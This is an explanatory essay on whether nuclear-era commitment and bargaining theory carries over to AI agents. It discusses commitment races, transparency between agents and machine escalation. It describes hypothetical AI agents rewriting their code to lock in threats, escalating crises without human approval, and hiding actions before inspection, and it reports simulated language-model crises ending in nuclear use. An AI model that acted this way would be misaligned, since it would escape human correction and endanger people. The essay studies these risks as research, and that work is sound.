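# Where nuclear commitment precedents fail as analogies for AI agents

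## How commitment worked in nuclear crises and what it depended on

In bargaining theory, a party makes a commitment by removing or penalising some of its own later options so that others expect it to act in a certain way. Economists and strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were making threats of nuclear war that neither could sensibly carry out. They found that a government can gain by limiting its own options, but that if two governments both do so, they can end up in a war neither wanted.

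The same theory now comes up in discussions of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, often for a person or an organisation. Some researchers expect the nuclear logic to apply more strongly to AI agents that bargain with each other. Others think the comparison is misleading. They disagree about whether AI agents would fall into lock-in more or less often than governments did in nuclear crises. Lock-in occurs when a commitment has become harmful and its maker has no workable way to withdraw it. This question about bargaining between AI agents is separate from whether states can deter each other from building advanced AI, where governments do the bargaining.

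### Threats that deter and threats that compel

Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from doing something, and compellence uses one to make an opponent do something or stop what it is already doing. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road only has to stay there, because whoever comes along must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to arrange to hit it unless it does, which is harder to arrange and harder to believe. *Arms and Influence* (Schelling 1966) adds that compellence needs a deadline, because without one the opponent can keep putting off compliance, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely.

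Either kind of threat works only if it is credible, meaning the other side believes it because carrying it out is either automatic or better for the threatener than backing down. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book, that some threats are credible from the start. Nobody imagined that Churchill had to calculate whether the British should fight an invasion on their own beaches. Going to war with Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, and a government has to work to make that kind of threat persuasive. The threatener need not be the stronger side. According to *The Art of Commitment*, Western governments stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough and likely enough to fight that Hungary did not seem worth the risk, whichever side might be hurt worse.

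Nuclear threats are especially hard to make credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain why in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats. Using nuclear weapons against an opponent whose forces can survive a first attack and hit back may be irrational, because it would probably lead to the attacker's own destruction, and the opponent knows this.

### A game of Chicken

Strategists often model the predicament as Chicken, a two-player game in which each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does. Suppose governments A and B are in a dispute. If only one backs off, it gets -1 and the other gets 1. If both back off, each gets 0, and if neither does, they go to war and each gets -10. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

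| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to yield, A does better by standing firm. If A expects B to stand firm, A does better by yielding, since −1 is better than −10. The same holds for B, so the payoffs alone do not determine who gives way.

If A destroys its own ability to yield, and B learns of this before choosing, B can only choose between −1 for yielding and −10 for not yielding, so it yields. A wins because it has removed one of its own options. In a legal phrase that Schelling borrowed, A leaves B the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident, like a driver going too fast to stop while the other driver still can.

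A commitment works only if B learns of it in time. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by mail, where a signature binds the writer at once but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If their letters cross, both are bound to incompatible demands, which add up to more than there is to divide, and there is no sale. In the game above, each side loses 10 when this happens. The danger comes from the verification lag, the time between one party making a commitment and the other confirming it.

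A simple calculation shows how the lag should affect A's decision. Let *r* be the chance that B has already bound itself and the news has not yet reached A. If A binds itself, it gets −10 with probability *r* and +1 otherwise. If A waits, it gets −1 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise, assuming that both governments back off when neither is bound. Binding is better only while *r* is below one in ten. If the loss from war is 1,000 instead of 10, which is closer to the nuclear case, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. Schelling observed, without using numbers, that once both sides recognise they might commit at the same moment, this recognition discourages them from committing.

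### Binding oneself, and leaving something to chance

Schelling argued that one way to make a threat believable, when both sides know that carrying it out would be senseless, is to change the threatener's incentives so that carrying it out makes sense. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which became a chapter of the 1960 book, uses a house sale as its standard illustration. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. Saying so would prove nothing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

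Governments also committed themselves in rougher ways. The United States stationed troops in Europe as a "trip wire", so that Soviet leaders would expect a European war to involve America even if America no longer wanted to fight. Negotiators stirred up public opinion at home until it would not allow concessions, or let a legislature fix their position and then go into recess. Schwartz and Horowitz add automation, because a leader has no chance to reconsider if a machine launches without a further human decision. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated retaliation system.

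Few of these commitments were absolute. Schelling conceded that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Once a threat has failed to deter, the commitment only pushes both sides towards a harm that neither wants, so both have an interest in undoing it. Schelling described how a shrewd opponent helps by finding an interpretation under which the commitment never quite applied or a small concession does not breach it. Most human commitments were vague, which was a nuisance to the party making the threat but also made this kind of escape possible.

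Binding has a drawback when the threatened act is nuclear war, because few governments are willing to commit themselves to certain destruction. Schelling's other answer was to threaten a risk. If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown both himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the threat is not believable. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it *might* tip over, his companion has a reason to row. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. It works only if the chance is real, which means the uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control. A leader who announces that he may or may not retaliate, as he sees fit, has kept the decision for himself, and the opponent will guess that he will decide against it when the time comes.

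Brinkmanship therefore means coercing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, where two people roped together may slip despite their best efforts. He rejected the picture of a cliff edge where a person stands firmly and decides whether to jump. Even a small risk can be enough to coerce. In the version of Chicken where war has a payoff of −1,000, suppose B will win the dispute by holding out if no war happens first. A chance of war of about one in 500 is enough to make conceding the better choice for B. A modest risk also leaves room for error. If a government threatens certain war and has misjudged its opponent, it must go to war or lose its credibility. If it instead creates a one-in-twenty risk and the opponent carries on, there is still a 95% chance that both survive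 the mistake.

But A runs the same risk as B, so the outcome depends on which of them will accept more of it. Schelling later called this a "competition in risk taking", a phrase Schwartz and Horowitz quote. Scholars disagree about whether governments have won much this way, so the nuclear record is a less certain guide than the theory suggests. Schelling believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. In the later literature that Schwartz and Horowitz review, Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear weapons can be effective tools of coercion, while Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, using statistics and case studies, find little evidence that they are useful for more than self-defence.

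### Why rational parties fight

Schelling explained how a party wins a bargain. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states ever fail to reach one, given that war is costly and both sides know it. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth an average of $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so any peaceful division that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Such bargains exist whenever war destroys something, at least for parties that do not enjoy gambling and can divide what they are fighting over.

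One of the two explanations that Fearon found to hold up is that states have private information and reason to misrepresent it. If each state were sure of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. They could correct this mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains from looking stronger or more determined than it is. If declaring resolve won concessions, irresolute states would declare it too, so the listener learns nothing from the declaration. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but made little impression in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would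 avoid, such as mobilising troops, and such steps carry a real danger of war. Sometimes a state cannot even reveal what it knows. Before the war of 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at one in two. Japan could hardly explain why its prospects were better than Russia thought, since Russia would not have believed it and the explanation would have given away the plan.

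Fearon's other explanation is that the parties cannot bind themselves to a deal. Two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise not to. The prospect of future dealings does not help, because the victim would be dead. States are in this position when striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose that in the $100 dispute whoever attacks first wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no division of the $100 gives both that much. Similarly, a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its greater power later, so its rival may prefer to fight while the odds are better. Fearon judged that this problem of shifting power has been more common in history. He thought that first-strike advantages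 seldom cause wars on their own and mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

Fearon considered a third explanation for war, that some prizes cannot be divided, but found it weaker because states can usually pay each other off or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. Two limits of Fearon's account matter for any analogy: it covers only rational parties that act as one, and it sets aside wars in which leaders gain while others bear the harm, although he thought these very important in practice. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular dispute ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came down heads.

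Schelling treats the ability to bind oneself as a bargaining advantage, while Fearon treats the lack of it as a cause of war. The $100 dispute is compatible with both accounts. If only one side binds itself to accept no less than $65, the other does better to take $35 than to fight for $30. If both bind themselves to $65, they have claimed $130 between them, and they fight. Suppose they split the money evenly if neither commits. War is only $5 worse than giving in, so a side that doesn't know whether the other has committed gains on average by committing, as long as the chance that the other has done so is below three in four. In the nuclear game, that threshold was one in a thousand. Bargainers with little to lose from a breakdown therefore have much less reason to hold back from committing. The same ability to bind oneself would let the gunslingers put down their guns if they applied it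 to a promise instead of a threat.

### What the theory took for granted

Schelling and Fearon wrote about governments, and several facts about the people who run them entered the theory without much comment.

Commitment in nuclear crises depended partly on both sides having days to think, rather than seconds. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might set off total war, and had the wheel spin once a day. He added that the chance on each spin must not be too high, because the opponent needs time to collect himself and comply. The crisis of July 1914 moved at about this pace, though days were sometimes too few. The German ambassador in London began to report on 26 July that Britain might join a war, but the British foreign secretary may not have grasped the need for a stronger warning until the 29th, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back off.

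Commitment also depended on neither side being able to read the other's intentions directly. Fearon's private-information explanation for war rests entirely on this condition. So does most of the art of commitment, because if a seller could read a buyer's mind, bluffing would be useless and the buyer would have to actually bind himself.

The people making the threats also answered to others. Schelling's negotiators make it harder for themselves to concede by involving voters, union members and legislatures. A leader who threatens in public and then retreats incurs what political scientists call an audience cost, usually imposed by people at home. Fearon noted that this falls outside any model that treats the state as a single actor. Leaders were also afraid, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The payoff table represents fear only as a large negative number. In a crisis, fear might make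 a leader more careful, or it might produce the "nervous, hot-headed, frightened, desperate decision" that Schelling, in *Arms and Influence*, wanted strategists to plan for.

Finally, commitment in nuclear crises depended on somebody deciding to make it. Schelling said that his theory assumed conscious calculation, and that the result might be a good approximation of behaviour or a caricature. He knew that not all commitments were calculated. An observer can seldom tell a calculated commitment from an instinctive or accidental one, and a truly obstinate man bargains better than a clever one who is pretending to be obstinate. But the theory was about commitments people chose to make, not about the obstinacy of particular people.

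An AI agent may meet none of these conditions in full. It can make an offer, perhaps an irrevocable one, in a fraction of a second, though it may be able to confirm the other side's commitments just as quickly. It runs on code that another party could in principle inspect or copy. It has no voters, and whether anyone would punish it for backing down depends on who deploys it and what they can see. It is unclear whether anything in it has the effect that fear had in 1962. And its readiness to hold out for a demand may be a disposition, a stable tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, that emerged in training without anyone choosing it.

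## The case that the nuclear logic applies to AI agents with greater force

Governments in nuclear crises found it hard to bind themselves, and most of their commitments left some way out, but an AI agent that could rewrite its own code might easily bind itself with no way out. The best-known argument that this would make ruinous commitments more likely is *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes a situation in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and he did not say that disaster was the default outcome. By September 2020 he had added a note ranking the problem among the most important things to think about.

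### Why each agent wants to commit first

The argument is about agents that choose their actions entirely by the consequences they expect. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrow sense of the word. They are "cowards", in Kokotajlo's terms, because they ignore how their present options came about and so give in even when someone has maliciously arranged things to make giving in their best option. They are also "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

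Concern for reputation usually limits this. Even a consequentialist will refuse to hand over its lunch money if paying one bully would attract others. But reputation matters less when the stakes of a single encounter are enormous. Two consequentialists playing Chicken then each gain by being the first to throw out the steering wheel. A potential victim can protect itself by committing never to give in, but it must do so before it learns of a threat, so defensive agents have the same reason to hurry as aggressive ones. Repeated dealings do not reliably solve the problem either. The folk theorem in game theory shows that they can sustain very lopsided outcomes.

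Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and makes choices along the way, so committing "first" here means committing before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of the date. Suppose agent A commits on Monday to demanding most of a prize, and agent B, which knows nothing about A, commits to the same demand on Friday. B acted four days later, but A's commitment had no influence on it, and the two collide. Now suppose instead that by the Sunday before, B has studied A closely enough to predict Monday's commitment. B is already in the weaker position of the second mover, even though A hasn't committed yet, because B can only choose the best response to a demand it knows is coming. Schelling's crossed letters collided because the post was slow, whereas these agents could collide because each deliberately committed before finding out about the other.

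Kokotajlo was most worried about agents that adopt what decision theorists call updatelessness, which means following the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation. Adopting it is like making many commitments at once, and an agent has to decide how long to think first. He thought the pressure would be worst in acausal bargaining, where parties who may never communicate settle on terms by predicting or simulating each other's reasoning. An agent cannot bluff if others can observe its thoughts, and the longer it thinks, the more it may learn about demands that it will then feel compelled to meet. Acausal bargaining is speculative, but the race to commit first can arise without it, as in the game of Chicken, which needs only two drivers who can see each other.

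Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the collision and choose better commitments, because they would be choosing before they were wise enough to choose well. All of them would be better off if everyone learned more about the world and each other before committing to anything, but each gains by committing sooner.

### Why the human record may not be reassuring

Ruinous threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. *The Commitment Races problem* gives five reasons to doubt that they will be rare among AI agents too.

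Two of Kokotajlo's arguments concern the ability to commit. An AI agent could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves for life by deciding to. Kokotajlo's example is Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who devotes his life to revenge only because someone murdered his father. Others would also find an AI agent's commitment easier to believe, especially if they could predict its reasoning. Much of Schelling's work dealt with how hard it is to make threats binding and believable, and if Kokotajlo is right, AI agents would largely avoid that difficulty.

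Some AI agents may also be harder to retaliate against than any human bully, so they would have less to fear from making threats. Reputation may restrain them less too. A single threat could be severe enough to outweigh all later dealings, and an agent that does not expect to live among other powerful agents has less reason to worry that giving in once will invite more threats.

The remaining reason is that humans do make brutal threats and get into costly fights, especially where no authority governs them, and people should want AI to be less prone to this than humans are. This sets a standard for AI but gives no evidence that AI agents would behave worse than humans, so the case for a difference depends on the other four reasons.

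The claim about code is the most important of these and the easiest to question, because a commitment written into an agent's code is not final if the agent's owner can rewrite the code or switch the agent off. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI agents, points out that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people who want to bargain hard an incentive to delegate more to AI. If their rivals do the same and the commitments are incompatible, a race can follow. Actors with AI-controlled weapons might also use them to coerce others more often if they could make credible threats tied to complicated demands.

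*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) suggests that powerful AIs might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. This could help them cooperate, but it could also let several of them lock in incompatible demands.

### How two fair rules can clash

Neither side has to be greedy for this to happen. Kokotajlo imagined two advanced AIs that each think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently: one as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives. When they meet many years later, they end up locked into all-out war.

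Kokotajlo gave no numbers, but a simple numerical example shows how the two rules can give different results. Suppose two AI agents must agree on how to share ten hours on a computing cluster. Agent 1 can use all ten hours, and agent 2 can use at most five. If they fail to agree, neither gets any. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the hours each receives, the agents can agree on any split where *u*₁ is at most 10, *u*₂ is at most 5, and *u*₁ + *u*₂ is at most 10.

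The Nash rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where a gain is what a side gets beyond what it would have if talks failed. Five hours each gives a product of 25, and any other division gives less (six and four gives 24), so the Nash solution is (5, 5).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 hours for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2. Giving each two-thirds of its maximum uses exactly 10 hours, so the solution is (6.67, 3.33).

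Both rules are easy to defend. Agent 2 can say that equal shares are fair and that wanting more does not entitle an agent to more. Agent 1 can reply that equal shares give agent 2 everything it could use and give agent 1 only half. The table shows the total hours demanded when each agent insists on its share under one of the rules.

| | Agent 2 insists on Nash (5) | Agent 2 insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky (3.33) |
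|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists on Nash (5)** | 10: they agree | 8.33: they agree, with 1.67 to spare |
| **Agent 1 insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky (6.67)** | 11.67: no agreement | 10: they agree |

In the bottom left cell, the agents lose all ten hours over a difference of 1.67. If each has also bound itself to punish bullying, as in Kokotajlo's story, they do worse than zero.

An agent that calculated the odds would be careful about getting into this position. Agent 1 can count on 5 hours if it asks for no more, because neither rule gives agent 2 more than 5. Committing to 6.67 is worthwhile only if the chance that agent 2 has committed to 5 is below one in four. Agent 2 can likewise count on 3.33 hours, and committing to 5 is worthwhile only if the chance that agent 1 has committed to 6.67 is below one in three. Calculating agents therefore clash only when both think the risk is below these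 thresholds. That could easily happen if they commit before learning anything about each other, since they would have little basis for an estimate. Agents that follow their rule as a matter of principle would not make the calculation.

### Whether real agents would fall into the race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, objected that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The other player would then average slightly less than $5 and gain nothing by demanding more, however early it made the commitment. In the computing example, agent 2 would accept a demand for 6.67 hours just under three-quarters of the time, so the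 talks would fail about one time in four instead of every time.

Kokotajlo answered that this policy is not consequentialist in his sense, because once the demand has been made, $4 is better than nothing. He agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he was not sure that the AIs people build would be like that. On standard accounts of rationality, an agent should make the best response to whatever its opponent does, and developers might build this in. An AI might also acquire this habit early in its development, since it works well when there is nobody to bargain with. The AI might then already be in the race by the time it could change itself into something more sophisticated.

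In the discussion, Kokotajlo was nevertheless fairly hopeful. He thought that real agents, biological or artificial, would seldom start out as pure consequentialists unless someone deliberately built them that way. Their history would probably have given them defences against exploitation. They could also learn from human history, in which many cultures have punished oath-breakers and developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests deal with one another. If an agent expects to meet many others with such defences, it has reason not to make threats, which would waste resources, start fights and perhaps lead the others to gang up on it. An agent could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it understood bargaining better. Kokotajlo expected AIs to handle these problems considerably better than humans do, but he still counted commitment races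 among his top priorities.

Defences against exploitation can also cause collisions. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has argued that a commitment to fairness does not settle which demand is fair. He points out that an equal split is an obvious choice when both sides are in the same position, but several outcomes can look fair when their positions differ. If agent 2 could also use all ten hours of computing time, both rules would give (5, 5) and would not clash. DiGiovanni adds that agents in a commitment race do not yet have common knowledge about each other when they choose, so neither can rely on the other to have chosen the same standard.

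A refusal to be exploited deters only opponents who adjust to it. An opponent may already have committed to a large demand because it reasoned that compromising would reduce its bargaining power. Kokotajlo accepted this point. An agent that never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them, but it can still suffer if the other side carries them out. Opponents may rarely make such commitments, since they would need to have very little to lose to find them attractive, but it is hard to know what an AI with unusual goals would prefer. DiGiovanni also warns that skill at other problems does not imply skill at commitment races. One proposed safeguard is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever their original strategies were.

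Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less hopeful than Kokotajlo. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doubted that it had a good solution even in theory. He also thought humans were a poor model for AIs. Many people give in to empty threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists, so AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might be no better. They might do worse, because future threats could be unlike anything in human experience. Today's exploiters need their victims alive and able to work, but a future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let that AI take over.

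In reply, Kokotajlo compared the situation to kidnapping. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He conceded that AIs that deferred to humans would be roughly as good at this as humans are, and he attributed a good part of the risk of terrible conflict to this possibility. AIs that learned from humans might surpass them, depending on how they learned. This answer is only partly reassuring, because the comparison relies on an authority stronger than the kidnappers, and he had originally argued that brutal threats are most common under anarchy.

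### An attempt to solve the problem

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that superintelligent agents could escape the race altogether because the time pressure is an illusion. On this view, an agent only has to commit before it looks at what the other side has committed to, and it can put off looking for as long as it likes. It can therefore think carefully, choose a reasonable demand, commit to it, and only then look.

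Two demands chosen in this way might still overlap a little, so the proposal includes a graduated punishment. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each takes 50%, then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. Each side also destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. At 49% each side is two points short, so each loses one more point and drops to 48%. That increases the shortfall, which increases the punishment, and the shares settle at 47% each. The extra punishment is meant to discourage reckless demands. Without it, a side could demand 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and still keep 49% if it was wrong.

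This prevents a small disagreement from destroying everything, but the losses grow quickly. Under the same rule, each side's share falls three points below 50% for every point by which both demands exceed 50%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%. In the computing example, the demands added up to about 117% of what was available. Two equal demands with that total would destroy half the pie. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps.

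The proposal also depends on being able to avoid looking. A critic of Kokotajlo's original argument had similarly suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by removing their own steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is rather like making a commitment, since the driver chooses to act on a prior guess and hopes the other will adjust.

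On 13 April, a day after posting the 2025 proposal, its author added a note at the top putting the chance that the solution worked at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent following the proposal could add an exception and yield to any opponent that had made itself completely inflexible without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, since an opponent that did not know about the exception cannot have been encouraged by it. But if agents adopt the exception, those that make themselves inflexible without knowing about it benefit, and the race to commit may start again.

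A commenter had offered a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing an inflexible opponent punishes its earlier decision to become inflexible, so agents that expect refusal will stay flexible. The author thought this might be the better account, but was less certain than before that commitment races end fairly. They still defended the graduated punishment as a way to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but no longer as proof that agents could avoid the race.

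## Three reasons given for thinking that the precedents mislead

According to the argument about commitment races, the nuclear logic should work more strongly among AI agents than it did among governments. Other researchers think the nuclear precedents are a poor guide, but for different reasons. Some expect AI agents to settle disputes that governments could not, because the agents could show each other their intentions and bind themselves to a deal. Others expect machines to lack the fear and judgement that kept nuclear crises from becoming wars. Today's AI systems also may not make commitments in Schelling's sense at all.

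### AI agents might bargain better than governments

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton considers whether Fearon's two causes of war, private information and the inability to commit to a deal, would persist among AGIs (AI systems with at least broadly human abilities).

To deal with private information, each agent could copy itself and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would send back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. An AI agent in Japan's position in 1904 could let a copy of its opponent study the war plan and report only the odds.

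The $100 dispute shows how much this might save. Suppose A has a secret weapon that gives it a 70% chance of winning a war, while B, unaware of the weapon, puts its own chance at 80%. War costs each side $20, so fighting is worth $50 to A and $60 to B, and no division of $100 satisfies both. If B's copy inspects the weapon and reports only that A has a 70% chance of winning, B will value fighting at just $10. They can then split the money 70 to 30, leaving each $20 better off than if they fought. A would agree to the inspection only if B had already bound itself to accept that split and not to exploit what its copy saw. According to a 2022 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton, agents that can disclose information on such conditions always have a stable outcome available that wastes nothing, though they may not find it.

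The inability to bind oneself has a similar remedy. Two AGIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, and hand control to it. Fearon's gunslingers would in effect give their guns to a sheriff they had designed together. Clifton's example is a holy site that two countries cannot divide. Both would prefer a lottery to a war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless control had passed to a successor built to honour it.

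Clifton nevertheless gives three reasons why conflict could persist. First, a more transparent successor may take a long time to design, and an agent that stops to build one may fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Second, AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or examine an opponent's inner workings, in which case early AGIs might be little better than people at making peace. Third, some facts may be very hard to disclose. Learning how willing a sufficiently complex system is to fight may require resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations. The first two problems would mostly belong to an early period, but a war or an irrevocable commitment from that period could outlast it.

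In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses Fearon's model to reach a gloomier conclusion, arguing that AI makes both of Fearon's problems worse. AI abilities are hard to measure, a trained system's reasoning is hard to read, and such systems may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Humans and AI systems may also lack the shared landmarks that have helped people limit wars. Schelling observed that armies can stop at a shoreline without discussing it, because both sides recognise it as a natural place to stop, but an AI system may have no territory or cities for an opponent to spare.

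Part of this depends on the difference between people and machines, and would matter less between two AI agents, especially two copies of the same model. Goldstein's point about sudden growth applies to AI agents more easily. An agent due for a large upgrade next month is like Fearon's rising state, and a rival may prefer to force a confrontation now.

Perfect disclosure and perfectly binding treaties would not solve the problem that worried Kokotajlo. Clifton treats incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict, one that credibility does not remove. Partial progress could do harm, since agents whose threats are more credible may make more threats and end up carrying more of them out. Clifton suggests layered commitments as a safeguard: if two demands clash, both agents move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that fails. This works only if both sides adopt compatible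 procedures before the clash, so it moves part of the coordination problem to an earlier stage. The case for better bargaining therefore addresses Fearon's argument more fully than Kokotajlo's.

### The ways an AI agent could bind itself

Clifton's remedies assume that AI agents can make their commitments believable. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) classifies the available methods for doing so and finds serious weaknesses in each.

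The most direct method is for agents to have designs that others can read. Early writing on AI safety often assumed they would, but developers now build AI systems through large-scale training, and these systems may stay as opaque as brains. Leskelä points out that they could even be worse than humans at judging one another's honesty, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together, while two separately trained AI systems might share very little. Later systems might redesign themselves to be readable, because readable agents could make more deals. But an agent could still cheat by secretly setting something in motion before it let others inspect it.

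If agents cannot read each other, they could jointly build a much more powerful system to check whether each party meant what it promised. This arbitrator would not need any power to punish. Leskelä worries that it might take more resources than the agents could gain from their deals. It is also unclear how much more powerful the arbitrator would have to be, since researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a nematode worm and still mostly don't understand how they work. One reader replied that this comparison may be too pessimistic, because the map leaves out the strengths of the connections, whereas an AI agent could hand over its whole network.

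A less demanding method relies on chains of trust. If agent A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together, then A and C can deal with each other through B. Such chains depend largely on which agents happen to resemble or have dealt with one another, although developers could create some links deliberately.

Agents could also commit themselves in ways that don't require anyone to read their minds. They could use a device simple enough for outsiders to understand, such as an automatic system for nuclear retaliation. But simple devices cope badly with surprises and cannot express a complicated agreement, and a clever agent might arrange its surroundings so that the device never goes off. Agents could instead send a delegate with different goals. For example, a manager paid to keep a company in a market regardless of profit will fight off a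 new competitor when the owners would have given way. But an AI delegate may be just as hard to understand as the agent that sent it.

Reputation is the most familiar method, but Leskelä considers it least reliable when the stakes rise over time. An agent that plans far ahead has reason to behave honestly while little is at stake, whatever it intends to do later. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of how it will act in a contest that could eliminate its rivals.

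Leskelä also argues that threats may need different methods from promises. Most ways of proving an intention take effort from both sides. A trading partner has reason to make that effort, but a target of extortion does not and may decline to verify the threat. If so, AI agents would find it easier to commit to cooperation than to coercion, which is the opposite of the worry behind the commitment race argument. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they suit destructive threats but represent trades poorly. Refusing to verify a threat also gives the target limited protection, since an agent can bind itself anyway and the refusal will not stop it from carrying out the threat. Leskelä calls this an unwise strategy for the threatener, but agents in a commitment race may commit before they have thought enough to recognize that.

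### Machines may lack what held people back

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology at King's College London, has a different objection to the precedents. Nuclear commitments were dangerous, but human psychology limited what the people who made them did next. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this made nuclear weapons less of a revolution than AI. Strategists in the 1950s and 1960s tried to replace emotion with calculation, yet the records of the Cuban Missile Crisis show "actors feeling their way forward amid great confusion and fear". The thought of nuclear war seems to have made senior officials on all sides more cautious. AI could actually remove emotion from strategy, which Payne suggests may be its greatest risk.

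Payne adds that a machine told to protect its owner's reputation for credibility might escalate too fast to reconsider. He also wrote in 2018 that AI systems do not readily fudge or settle for "good enough". This matters because vague commitments gave Schelling's negotiators a way out. But Payne was describing systems that maximise a fixed score. Agents built on today's language models can work with vague instructions, so this part of his argument has weakened.

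Payne (2019), in *AI Arms and Influence*, applies the argument to Chicken. He imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine", an AI system that can escalate a confrontation without anyone's approval. A government that switches one on and gives up the power to intervene has made a frightening threat, which might well work against a human opponent. But if the opponent has switched on its own machine, there is nobody for the threat to frighten. Payne argues that nobody can say when either machine would back down, because machines are not intimidated or fearful in the way people are, though he does not claim that the two would inevitably escalate to total destruction. He has since tested the idea in simulated crises between language models. According to a summary quoted in the blog post *It's so over*, nuclear weapons were used in nearly all of these crises.

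James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, puts more weight on judgement and communication. A government in a crisis has to show both that it is determined and that it is willing to hold back for now. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) argues that reading such a mixed signal takes empathy and experience, which machines lack, and that a crisis run at machine speed would leave no time for it. The best-known example of human judgement at work is from 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a computer warning of an American missile attack and correctly reported it as a malfunction.

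A war game run by the research organisation RAND gives this view some support. Human players acted out a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had partly autonomous forces. A summary of the findings, republished by DefenceTalk, reports that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation, and that players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), Payne recalled that each side assumed the other had left more to its machines and so felt pressure to escalate first. As far as he knew, no computers took part. The game is therefore evidence of how people behave when they expect the other side's machines to be ruthless, but it cannot show whether machines would be ruthless.

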